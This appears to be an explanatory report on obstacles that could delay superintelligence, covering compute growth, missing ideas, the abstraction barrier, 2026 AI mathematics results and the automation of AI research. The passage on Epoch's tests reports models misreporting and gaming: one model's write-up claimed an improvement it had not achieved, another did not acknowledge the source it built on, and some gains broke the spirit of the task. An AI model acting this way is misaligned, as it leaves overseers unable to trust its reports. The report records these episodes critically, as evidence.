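# Obstacles That Could Delay Superintelligence: Missing Ideas, Chips and Power, Measurement, and Cooperation

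## What is superintelligence, and what would it mean to delay it?

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) that outperforms large groups of human experts on nearly all intellectual tasks. Nobody had built such a system by December 2026, though the leading AI companies were openly working towards one and some forecasters expected it within a few years. Others expect a longer wait. Developers may need a new scientific idea, or they may run short of chips and electricity. They may be unable to measure abilities greater than their own, or they may choose to go more slowly. How much these obstacles matter depends on how demanding the definition of superintelligence is and on how developers would reach it.

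### AGI and superintelligence

The milestone before superintelligence is artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI with roughly the full range of human intellectual abilities. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI company Google DeepMind, sets AGI at the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks. Current models already surpass people at many things, so the first system to reach that level will be far better than a person at much of what it does.

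The bar for superintelligence is much higher. AlphaGo beat the world's best Go players, and AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins better than people can, but neither is a superintelligence because each excels in only one domain. Genewein and colleagues require better results than large groups of experts in virtually every domain. For example, they imagine tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts, about as many as in a whole research field or a large corporation, working for ten years on a single problem. A superintelligence would reliably do better than that group, in perhaps a tenth of the time. The imaginary experts may use only the technology and knowledge of 2010, because otherwise they could build a superintelligence and give it the problem, and no machine could ever count as better than they are.

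Earlier writers defined superintelligence differently. The philosopher David Chalmers's *The Singularity* (2010) required a system as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), which brought the subject to a wide public, defined it as a mind that thinks far better than people do in almost every field they care about. The choice of definition affects when superintelligence would arrive. On the DeepMind definitions, a system that matched the best human expert in every field would fall between AGI and superintelligence, so an obstacle that arose only above expert level would delay superintelligence but not that system. There is also no sharp threshold. Genewein and colleagues treat intelligence as a continuum, based on a theoretical score that averages an agent's performance over all computable tasks and gives simpler tasks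 more weight. Nobody can calculate that score exactly, so the definition is too imprecise to support a claimed delay of a few months.

### Four routes

Genewein and colleagues describe four routes from AGI to superintelligence, which developers can pursue at the same time. The most familiar is to build larger models with more data and computing power. The main uncertainty about this route is how much each increase in scale improves ability.

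Another route is to develop new methods. Today developers train a large neural network on human-made data, refine it in several stages and then freeze it, so that it learns nothing lasting from use. A different design might learn from far fewer examples or keep learning after release. Genewein and colleagues think it is nearly impossible to forecast when such a change would come.

Superintelligence could also emerge from large groups of AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own. Even if no single agent rose above human level, millions of them might divide up hard problems as companies and research fields do. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, estimated that developers could run about 25 times more AI instances each year at a near-constant level of ability, because the hardware for running them grows 2.5 times a year and the computing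 power each one needs falls about tenfold. It is less clear that a large group of agents would be more capable than any one of them. Human groups benefit from differences among their members, and a million copies of one model may differ very little.

The last route is recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI systems improves the next. The systems might write better code, design better chips, produce better training data, or specialise and reinvest what they save. There is no historical precedent for forecasting whether this process would accelerate sharply or fade after a few rounds.

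An obstacle seldom blocks all four routes. Genewein and colleagues expect the cost of chips and energy to become a major bottleneck if progress depends on scale alone, but to matter little if progress comes mainly from better methods.

### Compute and its growth

To train a model, a developer runs a vast number of examples through it and adjusts its internal numbers, called parameters, to improve its predictions. In later stages, the developer rewards the model for solving problems. Compute is the computing power used to train, test or run AI, counted in arithmetic operations. Algorithmic progress means finding ways to reach the same ability with fewer operations. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the gains from algorithmic progress, so a developer that keeps the same chips but makes its methods three times as efficient triples its effective compute.

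Genewein and colleagues put the growth of effective compute together from three trends:

| Source of growth | Yearly growth |
|---|---|
| Hardware: more compute per dollar | 1.5 times |
| Investment: more dollars spent on hardware | 2.5 times |
| Algorithms: less compute for the same result | 3 times |
| Effective compute | 11.25 times, rounded down to 10 |

The hardware and investment figures together give growth of 3.75 times a year, close to the roughly fourfold yearly growth in the compute of the largest training runs over the past decade. The algorithmic figure rests on older evidence from image recognition, where the compute needed to match AlexNet, the program that set off the current wave of neural networks, has fallen about threefold a year since 2012. A more recent estimate for modern models is about sixfold, which would raise the combined growth to 22.5 times a year. Tenfold is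 therefore a cautious figure, though Genewein and colleagues warn that the errors in the three factors compound.

MacAskill and Moorhouse started from slightly different numbers, 4.5 times a year for training compute and 3 times for algorithms, and also arrived at a combined rate of more than tenfold a year. They did not expect that rate to last. Over the following decade, they allowed for a further 10,000-fold increase in the compute of the largest training runs, before power and other limits stopped it, and a 1,000-fold gain from algorithms. Together these multiply to ten million-fold, or about fivefold a year. At tenfold a year, developers would reach the same total in seven years instead of ten, so on these assumptions the slowdown adds three years.

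Growth in effective compute does not translate directly into ability. Progress is steady if each tenfold increase adds a fixed amount of ability, and explosive if ability rises in proportion to effective compute. Genewein and colleagues leave open which description is better. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that OpenAI trained GPT-4 (2023) with 100,000 to a million times the effective compute of GPT-2 (2019). GPT-2 wrote grammatical text that meant little, while GPT-4 could answer sophisticated questions about law and science.

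### Where the question of obstacles comes from

The idea that superintelligence might arrive quickly goes back to the statistician I. J. Good. In 1965 he reasoned that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, so each generation would build a cleverer one, leading to an "intelligence explosion". Chalmers turned this into a formal argument to test it, and identified three places where it could fail.

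The loop might be weak. Chalmers thought diminishing returns were the most serious danger of this sort: a 10 per cent gain in intelligence might lead to a 5 per cent gain in the next generation, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. The total gain would never exceed about 21 per cent, however many generations followed. The loop might also improve one ability, such as programming, without improving the abilities people care about, such as solving scientific problems. Finally, people or machines might be able to continue but not do so. Chalmers called whatever prevents them a "defeater". Some defeaters are circumstances, such as a war or a lack of resources. Others involve motive, as when people no longer want to build such systems or actively stop one another from building them.

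Chalmers judged motivational defeaters the most likely, though he doubted that anyone could prevent the technology indefinitely. When he asked cadets and staff at the US military academy at West Point, they agreed that their government would not try to prevent it, since a foreign power might then develop it first. In 2010, he thought that software was the biggest bottleneck to human-level AI and that no one had come close to finding the right algorithms. Hardware has since mattered more than he expected. Genewein and colleagues attribute AI's recent success to scale, although the algorithms also improved a great deal.

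Bostrom compressed the matter into one equation, which *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group summary of the relevant chapter, gives as follows:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort that goes into improving a system, and recalcitrance is the system's resistance to improvement. Suppose a system contributes effort in proportion to its own intelligence while outside researchers add a fixed amount. If recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. Bostrom thought recalcitrance might even fall around human level, because only one insight might be missing, a machine could quickly read what humanity has written, and its owners could buy more hardware. A comment under the summary replies that developers would have used up the text and the hardware on the way to human level. This has largely happened with text, since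 developers trained their models on much of the internet long before anyone had AGI.

In *Don't Fear the Reaper*, Benthall (2017) kept the equation but assumed that recalcitrance also rises in proportion to intelligence, because the easy discoveries come first. The numerator and denominator then grow together, their ratio settles at a constant, and intelligence grows linearly instead of exploding. Benthall added that a machine cannot improve its predictions indefinitely by rewriting itself. Its calculations can at best become exact and its hardware limits its speed, so it eventually needs better chips and better data from outside. This is a good argument against an explosion in a program that improves itself in isolation, but a much weaker one against an explosion at a company that buys chips and collects data every day. Benthall did not think it decisive. The philosopher David Thorstad went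 further in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022), arguing that the idea of an intelligence explosion rests on scientifically implausible assumptions about growth.

### Blockers, frictions and deliberate slowdowns

Bostrom's fraction does not distinguish obstacles that stop progress from those that slow it, which matters for the size of a delay. A blocker holds progress at a plateau until somebody removes it, so the delay lasts as long as the blocker does. A friction only slows progress, so the delay grows with the amount of progress still needed. If growth in effective compute fell from tenfold to fivefold a year, a thousandfold increase would take 4.3 years instead of three, and a millionfold increase would take 8.6 years instead of six.

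It is hard to tell the two apart in advance. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares want governments to forbid the development of superintelligence because they expect it to kill everyone. In *But aren't there big obstacles to reaching superintelligence?*, they say it is unclear whether any real obstacles remain, and they expect researchers to overcome any that do. They point out that programs could not recognise a cat, then could not play Go, then could not hold a conversation, and that each time researchers found a way. This record supports the view that few obstacles are permanent. It is weaker evidence that researchers overcome them quickly, since by the same account computers struggled for decades to tell a cat from a car.

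A deliberate slowdown differs from both because people choose it, whether through law, by agreement or after an accident, and can reverse it. It may be a friction, as when a regulator requires lengthy tests before each release, or a blocker, as when governments forbid training runs above a certain size. Genewein and colleagues list it as a potential bottleneck and name competition between companies and between states as the main force against it.

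### Delay of what?

In this report, delaying superintelligence means delaying the date when someone builds it, which can be far from the date when AI transforms the economy. Genewein and colleagues illustrate the difference by supposing that the best models stop improving altogether while the cost of running them keeps falling fourfold a year. Work that takes a billion dollars of compute today would then cost about a quarter of a million dollars in six years and just under a thousand dollars in ten, so machines could take over a great deal of intellectual work without any superintelligence. A superintelligence could also be built before the economy changes much, because it would still have to wait for experiments, factories and permits. Slow adoption by businesses is therefore no reason to expect a later superintelligence, except where it cuts the revenue that pays for chips.

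### Four tests for an obstacle

An argument that something will delay superintelligence has to establish four things: that the missing thing is necessary, that it will be scarce when it matters, that nothing else, including AI itself, can replace it, and how long the delay would last. One example is the worry that AI will run out of training data, which Genewein and colleagues call the "data wall".

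Developers need fresh human writing if they plan to reach superintelligence by training ever larger models on text, but they need it much less if a new method learns from fewer examples or if large groups of existing models are enough.

Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that high-quality text will run out later this decade. A shortage can delay superintelligence only if it begins before superintelligence is reached and no other shortage is already limiting progress more. At any moment one constraint, the binding constraint, sets the pace, and easing the others changes little. For example, more text will not help developers who lack the chips to train on the text they already have.

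The limited supply of human-made training data, or "data wall," looks weakest as an obstacle where developers can use compute to generate replacement data. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess and Go at a superhuman level from games against itself, and artificially generated practice problems already play a major part in training language models. But models that train repeatedly on their own unfiltered output stagnate or get worse.

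For that reason Genewein and colleagues think a shortage of data could slow progress without stopping it, provided that developers can generate data as fast as they scale everything else. Generating the data would take extra compute, and the resulting delay depends on how fast compute grows. While effective compute grows tenfold a year, an obstacle that doubles the amount required adds less than four months, and one that multiplies it by a hundred adds two years.

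## Does superintelligence need ideas that nobody has had yet?

Developers can often answer a shortage of data by spending more on compute. They cannot buy a missing idea in the same way, because nobody knows beforehand what it is or how much work it will take to find. The argument that such an idea will hold up superintelligence has four premises:

1. Present methods produce systems that lack certain abilities.
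2. A superintelligence needs those abilities.
3. Larger models, more data and more compute will not supply them.
4. Nobody can predict when researchers will have the ideas that would.

If all of this is true, the missing idea is a blocker and not a mere friction.

### The missing abilities

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs the start-up Safe Superintelligence, argued in a November 2025 interview that new ideas are needed. According to The Decoder's *Ilya Sutskever says a new learning paradigm is necessary* (2025), he called 2020 to 2025 an "age of scaling", when every company followed the same recipe because adding data and compute reliably worked. He thought AI was now returning to an "age of research". Within days he qualified this, writing that present methods would keep improving without a stall but that "something important" would still be missing.

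In April 2026, Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis gave a more specific list of the gaps: continual learning, memory, reasoning and consistency (Tom's Guide, *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*, 2026).

Continual learning means learning from new experience after training has ended, and retaining what was learned. A person who makes a mistake at work on Monday can avoid it on Tuesday. A frozen language model keeps what it works out during a task only while the record of that task remains in its context, the text it can take into account at once. Developers cannot simply keep training it on each day's work, because neural networks tend to overwrite old skills as they learn new ones, a problem called catastrophic forgetting.

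Lasting memory is a related difficulty. Today's language models use a network design called the transformer, which relates every word in its context to every other. The computation this takes grows with the square of the context's length, so a text ten times as long needs about a hundred times as much. Contexts have grown much longer anyway, but assistants still lose track of details over long conversations and tasks.

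Sample efficiency is how few examples a learner needs to acquire a skill. Sutskever's example is a teenager who learns to drive in about ten hours, on a fraction of the data that an AI system requires. The comparison leaves out the roughly sixteen years of seeing and moving that the teenager has had before the first lesson. Sutskever suspects that emotions help people learn by letting them sense how well they are doing long before they see the final result. He also allows for another explanation, that human neurons may do more computing than researchers think. In that case, part of the gap would come from a shortage of hardware, and no new idea would close that part without much more computing power.

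Users notice the lack of reliable reasoning more than any other missing ability. Sutskever described a model that fixes a bug in a program, introduces another, and then restores the original bug when asked to fix the new one. He blamed reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which developers reward a model for solving problems. Developers choose those problems, and they often unintentionally pick ones that resemble the tests used to judge the model. Models also state falsehoods with confidence, which Genewein and colleagues attribute partly to training on text that has no labels showing how certain each statement is.

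Both men have a stake in what they say. Sutskever raised $3 billion for a company that bets on research over scale, and he declines to describe his ideas, so outsiders can't check them. Hassabis expected AGI within two to three years when he spoke again in October 2026, which suggests that he sees the gaps as work in progress. But the claim that gaps exist does not depend on either man, because Genewein and colleagues report a fairly broad consensus that the present recipe, which produces a model whose weights no longer change, is not enough even for AGI.

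### Scale, additions and replacements

The usual case for scale is the "bitter lesson" of the computer scientist Richard Sutton, who argued in 2019 that general methods that use more computing power keep beating methods that rely on human cleverness. Genewein and colleagues restate this lesson in terms of search. In their account, learning is a search among possible models of the world and planning is a search among possible futures, so more compute means more search and therefore more intelligence.

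Genewein and colleagues then point out that brute-force search fails even in chess, where strong programs win by searching selectively, with good judgement about which positions deserve attention. That judgement comes from assumptions built into the system, which make it efficient but also limit what it can ever do, however much compute it has. Giving present models more time to think about each problem also improves their performance only up to a point. They conclude that individual systems will in practice need new methods as well as more compute, which supports the third premise with respect to pure scaling.

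Developers do not rely on scaling alone, however. Genewein and colleagues distinguish evolutions of the present approach, which add parts to it, from paradigm shifts, which replace its network design or its way of learning. They class continual learning, longer memory and better decision-making as evolutions because many researchers already work on them with the most advanced models. Some of the parts already exist. Models can look things up in an external store instead of holding everything in their context, and newer network designs process long texts with computation that grows only in proportion to the texts' length. Training has also changed considerably through such additions. Reinforcement learning and the other stages that follow the initial training on human text have begun to use as much compute as that initial training, and in some cases more.

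The strength of the argument therefore depends on what counts as a new idea. If any addition to current methods counts, superintelligence almost certainly needs new ideas, but researchers produce those every month. If only a replacement for current methods counts, nobody has shown that one is necessary. The faults most likely to require a replacement are those that might come from training on a fixed collection of other people's data. For example, a model that learns to act by reading about the actions of others may never learn what its own actions cause. Genewein and colleagues observe that all such faults have become less severe in newer models, though they do not rule out that some will prove fundamental.

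Past algorithmic progress has also come mostly from many small improvements, and much less from a few breakthroughs such as the transformer. This is good evidence that progress does not require a genius. It is weaker evidence about whether small improvements can produce abilities that systems still lack, because algorithmic progress is usually measured by how much less compute is needed to reach an ability that systems already have.

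It is also uncertain whether a superintelligence needs these abilities in their human form. A system can write notes and search them later. Its developer can also retrain it every few months on what all its copies have done, which passes each copy's experience to the rest in a way no human group can match. DeepMind's definition depends only on results, and a system could meet it by doing more in about a year than a whole research field could do in ten. The system would have to build on its own discoveries throughout that year, and nobody knows whether notes and occasional retraining would be enough. Sutskever instead imagines a "superintelligent 15-year-old" who knows little at first and can learn any job. For him the ability to learn is the superintelligence, so nothing could substitute for it.

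### The abstraction barrier

Alexander Lerchner, one of Genewein's co-authors, proposes that models trained mainly on human writing may be limited to concepts that people have already put into words. The DeepMind group calls this the abstraction barrier. Such a model could absorb and recombine human concepts faster than anyone, but it could not form a basic concept such as force or cause from raw observation, as people did over millennia of looking, guessing and testing. If so, the rapid rise in benchmark scores reflects mastery of what people already know, and it would slow as models reached the limits of that knowledge.

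Genewein and colleagues illustrate this with a thought experiment. Suppose a developer trained a modern model on the usual quantity of text, but the text contained only scientific knowledge from before Isaac Newton. They think it highly improbable that the model, lacking calculus, universal gravitation and electromagnetism, could reason its way to general relativity, let alone quantum mechanics. They are probably right, but no single person could have done it either. Physicists took more than two centuries to get from Newton's laws to general relativity, with telescopes, laboratories and several generations of colleagues. The example makes a good case that reading is not enough, but it leaves open whether a system of the present kind could reach such theories if it ran experiments and kept building on the results.

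Hassabis has proposed a fairer version, which he calls the Einstein test. As The Free Press Journal (2026) describes it, a developer would train a system on knowledge available up to 1911, which is all Einstein had to work from, and see whether it could derive general relativity as he did in 1915. Hassabis said in 2025 that AI systems of the time would clearly fail. A pass would be strong evidence against the barrier, but a failure would be harder to interpret. Far less text survives from before 1911 than from after, so the model would be weaker at everything, including tasks that require no originality. A single later document accidentally left in the training text could also reveal the answer.

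Lerchner's underlying claim is philosophical. He holds that computation alone cannot discover new basic concepts, and that doing so takes an agent with experience who connects symbols to the physical world. Many philosophers would dispute that, but there is a practical worry even if he is wrong. Someone has to test a new concept against reality before it is useful for prediction, and chemical reactions and living organisms do not speed up because the scientist is a machine. If superintelligence depends on such concepts, it can arrive no faster than experiments allow. The limit would be tighter for physics, biology and chip manufacturing than for software design, where many experiments run on computers.

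Originality also comes in degrees. Genewein and colleagues use the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden's distinction between combining familiar ideas, exploring an existing field of possibilities, and creating a new field. They place AI's achievements mostly in the first two categories. For example, the famous move with which AlphaGo surprised commentators in its 2016 match against Lee Sae Dol was exploration, because people had supplied the game and its rules. Genewein and colleagues suggest that the ability to create new fields, as the founders of quantum theory did, may distinguish a superintelligence.

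### The mathematics of 2026

Mathematics provides the most direct evidence on this question. In February 2026, the Harvard mathematician Lauren Williams said that AI was still "not so good at making a creative leap", in the Harvard Gazette's *When you do the math, humans still rule* (2026). She and ten colleagues had just given AI companies ten problems whose solutions they had not published, to test AI's limits.

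By December those limits had moved a long way. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted 32 of the top 100 as resolved within six months. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025, and the earlier record for a single year was four. Among the top 300 problems, only a fifth of AI's results were counterexamples, which are single cases that refute a conjecture and that a long search could find without much insight. Counterexamples made up a quarter of human results over the previous decade.

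Many of the solutions took little compute. In October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts, which it sorted into 372 families of related results. *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026) reports that an internal model attempted about 4,000 problems, mostly from a single prompt, and used an average of three hours of compute for each solution it found. If each family answers one problem, the model solved about one in eleven.

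The result that bears most on originality is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published it on 20 November 2026 after working with the company's model Claude. He wrote the 17-million-line proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly the standard statement of the hypothesis, and they ran the proof through several independent checkers, two of which have themselves been proved unable to accept a false proof.

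A correct proof may use only old ideas, but few people expected that for this problem. The mathematician Terence Tao said in March 2026 that his colleagues were "pretty sure" it would take a new type of mathematics, or a connection between areas that nobody had linked. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* quotes the remark.

Alpöge's account, which thezvi reproduces in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, describes a connection of that kind. The proof builds on an argument by the mathematician Sergei Stepanov, which proved a version of the hypothesis in a simpler setting called function fields. Stepanov's argument uses multiplicity, roughly the number of times a function equals zero at a point. Multiplicity has no obvious counterpart for whole numbers, because finding one would be something like differentiating a whole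 number. Alpöge planned to combine two ideas from a simplified problem and chose the setting in which to try it. Claude then proposed imitating multiplicity with a long chain of theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. The chain needed √X steps to handle a sum over the numbers up to X, or a thousand steps for the first million numbers. Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end.

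A person chose the direction, and the model found steps he had not foreseen. Jonathan Keating, a mathematician at Oxford, found many familiar ideas in OpenAI's October proof of a weaker result, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. He said people had toyed with them without putting them together. On a first look he thought the November proof "completely different", as Hindustan Times reports in *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* (2026). His Oxford colleague James Maynard noted that no human yet fully understood it, according to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Until somebody does, nobody can say with confidence whether the proof contains a new concept or an extraordinary combination of existing ones.

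One sign of a new idea is that other people can use it. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, a geometry problem open since 1946. A week later, human researchers adapted the technique to refute another major conjecture (The Decoder, *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings*, 2026). This is a small case, but it counts against the view that AI only rearranges what it has read.

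Some critics answer that solving problems is the wrong measure. One complaint about the October release, covered in Tom's Hardware's *AI causes uproar in mathematics as experts warn against sharing research*, was that it had produced no new fields of mathematical understanding. The complaint is fair, but the release was then about a week old, and new fields usually take years to form. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, the mathematician Bessis recalls a piece of his own work in which everything followed once he had the definitions right. A count of solved problems largely misses that kind of contribution. Every problem on djbinder's list is also one that people had already thought of and considered worth asking. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* adds that mathematicians learn which questions to ask by struggling with old ones. These critics have shown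 that the results of 2026 mostly didn't test whether AI systems can pose good questions or frame good definitions, but they haven't shown that AI systems can't.

It is also unclear how far the ability extends beyond mathematics. Yudkowsky takes the Riemann proof as a sign that similar methods could make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test". Understanding AI allows that systems able to solve the hardest mathematical problems might still struggle to plan a wedding. Physics gives some support to this more cautious view. Defector reports that an OpenAI researcher used 400 million tokens (the word fragments that models process) without finding a realistic quantum theory of gravity. Physicists have not found one either, so the failure does not show that AI is below human level, but it does suggest that AI will advance more slowly in fields that depend on experiment than in those where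 a computer can check the answer.

The proofs weaken the second premise more than the first. If the internal versions of these models were frozen after training, as released models are, then a system without continual learning solved problems that had been open for up to 167 years. In mathematics, at least, superhuman results did not require the missing abilities. But an organisation of experts also does work that has no clear test of success, and the abilities may matter more there.

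### The missing theory

A good theory of intelligence would settle much of this on paper, by showing how far present methods can go. The nearest thing to one is AIXI, an ideal agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined. AIXI is the agent with the highest possible value of the intelligence score on which Genewein and colleagues base their definitions:

score of an agent = sum over all computable environments of 2^(−K) × V

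Here V is the total reward the agent can expect in a given environment, and K is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that reproduces that environment. An environment that takes ten extra bits to describe has about a thousandth of the weight, since 2 to the power of 10 is 1,024.

AIXI starts with these weights as its beliefs about which world it is in. After each observation, it revises them by the rules of probability and chooses the action with the highest expected long-run reward. It explores when the information is likely to lead to more reward and stops when it is not. No agent can do better on average across all computable worlds.

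However, nobody can build AIXI, because finding the shortest program for a world would require knowing which programs eventually stop, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can determine this. Researchers have written programs that approximate AIXI and improve with more compute, but the simple versions need very rapidly growing amounts of it for each equal gain in intelligence. Compute alone could in principle lead to superintelligence and beyond, but the amount required rules this route out in practice.

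The theory gives some support to present methods. A model that learns to predict the next word across a vast range of text is doing roughly the same kind of prediction as AIXI. Recent work suggests that a good enough predictor could do most of what AIXI does, and developers who add planning to such a model are roughly following AIXI's design. But Genewein and colleagues, who include Hutter, call these arguments neither complete nor conclusive. AIXI's guarantee concerns average performance over every computable world, so a more specialised system might do better in the actual one. The original theory also leaves AIXI out of the world it reasons about, so AIXI cannot consider itself or other agents like it, though later work has begun to fix this.

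Superintelligence may not have to wait for a science of intelligence, because engineers often build things before there is a theory of how they work. Thomas Newcomen's steam engine was pumping water out of mines in 1712, more than a century before Sadi Carnot founded the theory of such engines in 1824. Genewein and colleagues compare AIXI to thermodynamics, which does not explain how to build a modern combustion engine, and they accept that somebody may build a superintelligence before the theory is finished. None of this shows that the present approach will get there. Without a theory, developers have to extrapolate from past results, and they would probably learn of a plateau only by reaching it.

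### Groups of AGIs

Another reply, from Genewein and colleagues, is that a large group of agents might become a superintelligence even if the abstraction barrier kept each agent at the level of AGI.

There is already one example of such a group. In September 2026 about 10,000 AI agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for fluid flow, in 88 hours, and checking took another 17 hours (Welingelichte Kringen, *AI kraakt 372 wiskundeproblemen*, 2026). If all the agents ran throughout, that is about a hundred years of continuous work by one agent. We can't tell from this result how much of the success came from working as a group, since a single stronger model might have managed it too.

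Genewein and colleagues note that agents in today's groups are often specialised only superficially, as copies of one model with different instructions, and that the gains come mostly from working in parallel. Parallel work helps when agents can divide a problem into parts, but it helps less when the problem needs a concept that no agent in the group can form, because a million copies would share the same limitation. The reply is therefore strong for missing memory or limited attention, where a group can divide the work, and weaker for the abstraction barrier.

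### After the missing idea

Even if superintelligence does need a new paradigm, the argument includes no estimate of how long it will take to find. Being unable to predict an idea is not evidence that it is far off. Forecasters expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis around 2035 until a week before it appeared. The wait also depends on who is looking, and AI systems may do some of the searching.

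The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes believes that large language models will not scale to superintelligence, but he does not find this reassuring. He expects that once researchers find the right paradigm, "very very little R&D" will separate the first version that does anything useful from full superintelligence, perhaps dozens or hundreds of person-years rather than millions. A company with 200 researchers could do a hundred person-years of work in six months. Byrnes stated this as an opinion and did not argue for it in that discussion. Another commenter in the discussion expected hundreds or thousands of person-years. That commenter doubted that a new system would go from nothing to far beyond human ability within days, but still thought that superintelligence might follow within months.

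A long wait for the idea would also leave developers with more hardware when it arrived. If physical compute grew 3.75 times a year, as Genewein and colleagues assume, developers would have about 740 times as much after five years. A new method might need much of that compute. It might instead learn so efficiently that it needed very little, and its developers could then run enormous numbers of copies from the first day.

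## Can AI systems find the missing ideas themselves?

If AI systems can do AI research, a shortage of ideas may end sooner than with people alone. But AI systems are not equally good at every part of research, which includes thinking of ideas, doing the engineering that turns them into code and experiments that run, and judging which ideas are worth testing and what the results show.

Researchers disagree about which part of research will be hardest to automate. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 AI researchers, mostly from leading companies and universities, held in August and September 2025. Fifteen distinguished having ideas from carrying them out, and they often expected ideas to be the harder part. Two interviewees thought AI systems could easily generate ideas in bulk and that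 the hard part was validation, or telling good ideas from bad ones. A doctoral student suggested that validation might be hard to learn because most research ideas are mediocre and a few matter enormously, while models tend to pick up what is typical in their data.

Opinions also differed by employer. Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research through gradual improvement, while academics more often expected obstacles that only a conceptual breakthrough would remove. Company researchers see the newest systems first, but their employers also need investors' confidence. Only 25 of the 182 people Field and colleagues invited took part, so the counts can't be taken as representative of the profession.

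### Engineering

OpenAI has published detailed figures on how well its agents do the work of its own researchers. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), agents completed 46 per cent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours in October, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13 to 35 per cent. Success depended heavily on the kind of work:

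| Task | Estimated success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code for the systems that run models for users | 25% |

The rates for technical questions and training environments come from a summary on the Russian site iXBT, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). OpenAI warned that its staff may have changed which tasks they delegate as the models improved, so the trend may not be due to better models alone. Work that looks finished can also contain mistakes that take people a long time to correct, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*.

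In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam uses OpenAI's data to argue that forecasters expect too much progress. Inside OpenAI, the length of task that agents complete 80 per cent of the time grew far more slowly from June to October than forecasts based on benchmarks had predicted. This is a fair warning about benchmarks, which favour tidy tasks that a program can mark. But progress could still be rapid, since the success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks doubled in seven months.

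*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested whole projects instead of single tasks. It used the research questions from two AI papers that human researchers had written but not yet published, so no model could have seen the answers. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how far developers can control them. The other was how to detect when a model for tabular data is given data unlike the data it was built for. For each question, an agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 worth of model use, rented chips and web access to write a paper good enough for a leading conference. The researchers who wrote the original paper would then grade it.

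The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. They overcame every technical obstacle except a bug in the software that ran them. Nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a survey question on this beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix.

AI systems have also done engineering that developers put to use. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol post-trained a smaller model, Luna, from a fairly vague instruction, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*. Post-training covers the stages that follow a model's initial training on text.

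### New ideas

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how the research group Epoch AI directly tested whether AI systems can invent a training method. Epoch chose a recent method by human researchers, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its own earlier mistakes. It then gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 hours on AI chips to devise a new post-training method that beat a strong existing one. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper or had access to the internet.

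On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35 per cent of SDPO's gain, but its method made training much slower. When Epoch compared scores at similar training times and excluded gains that broke the spirit of the task, the figure fell to 15 per cent, and even that seemed to come from copying older methods. Fable 5's method did not improve performance, although its write-up claimed an improvement.

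This is a demanding comparison, because SDPO is a method that worked. Many ideas from human teams fail, and few of those become papers used for comparison. A typical human team with the same 3,000 hours might have fallen short too. Epoch's result is good evidence that these models could not match a recent human success, but much weaker evidence of how they compare with an average researcher.

Epoch also tried two newer models that probably had the SDPO paper in their training data. GPT-6 Astra scored highest by building on a partial reconstruction of SDPO, which it did not acknowledge. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several failed experiments. Neither fully solved the task, so exposure to the idea was not enough. This seems to conflict with the agents' success at engineering in the study by Kirgis and colleagues. The difference may be that making a new method work requires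 finding out why early attempts failed, which takes judgement as well as code. Training text also contains little about newly invented methods.

An experiment on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures, illustrates the difference between a shallow change and a new idea. The aim was to minimise the time needed to train a neural network on a single chip to classify 94 per cent of the pictures correctly. The record was 1.98 seconds. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5 each had five attempts, with up to 100 million tokens per attempt and no internet access.

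Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could not beat the record. When they started from an older, slower program, they mostly shortened its training schedule, which the experimenters had padded to make sure the program reached 94 per cent. These changes are shallow because they adjust an existing recipe without adding anything to it.

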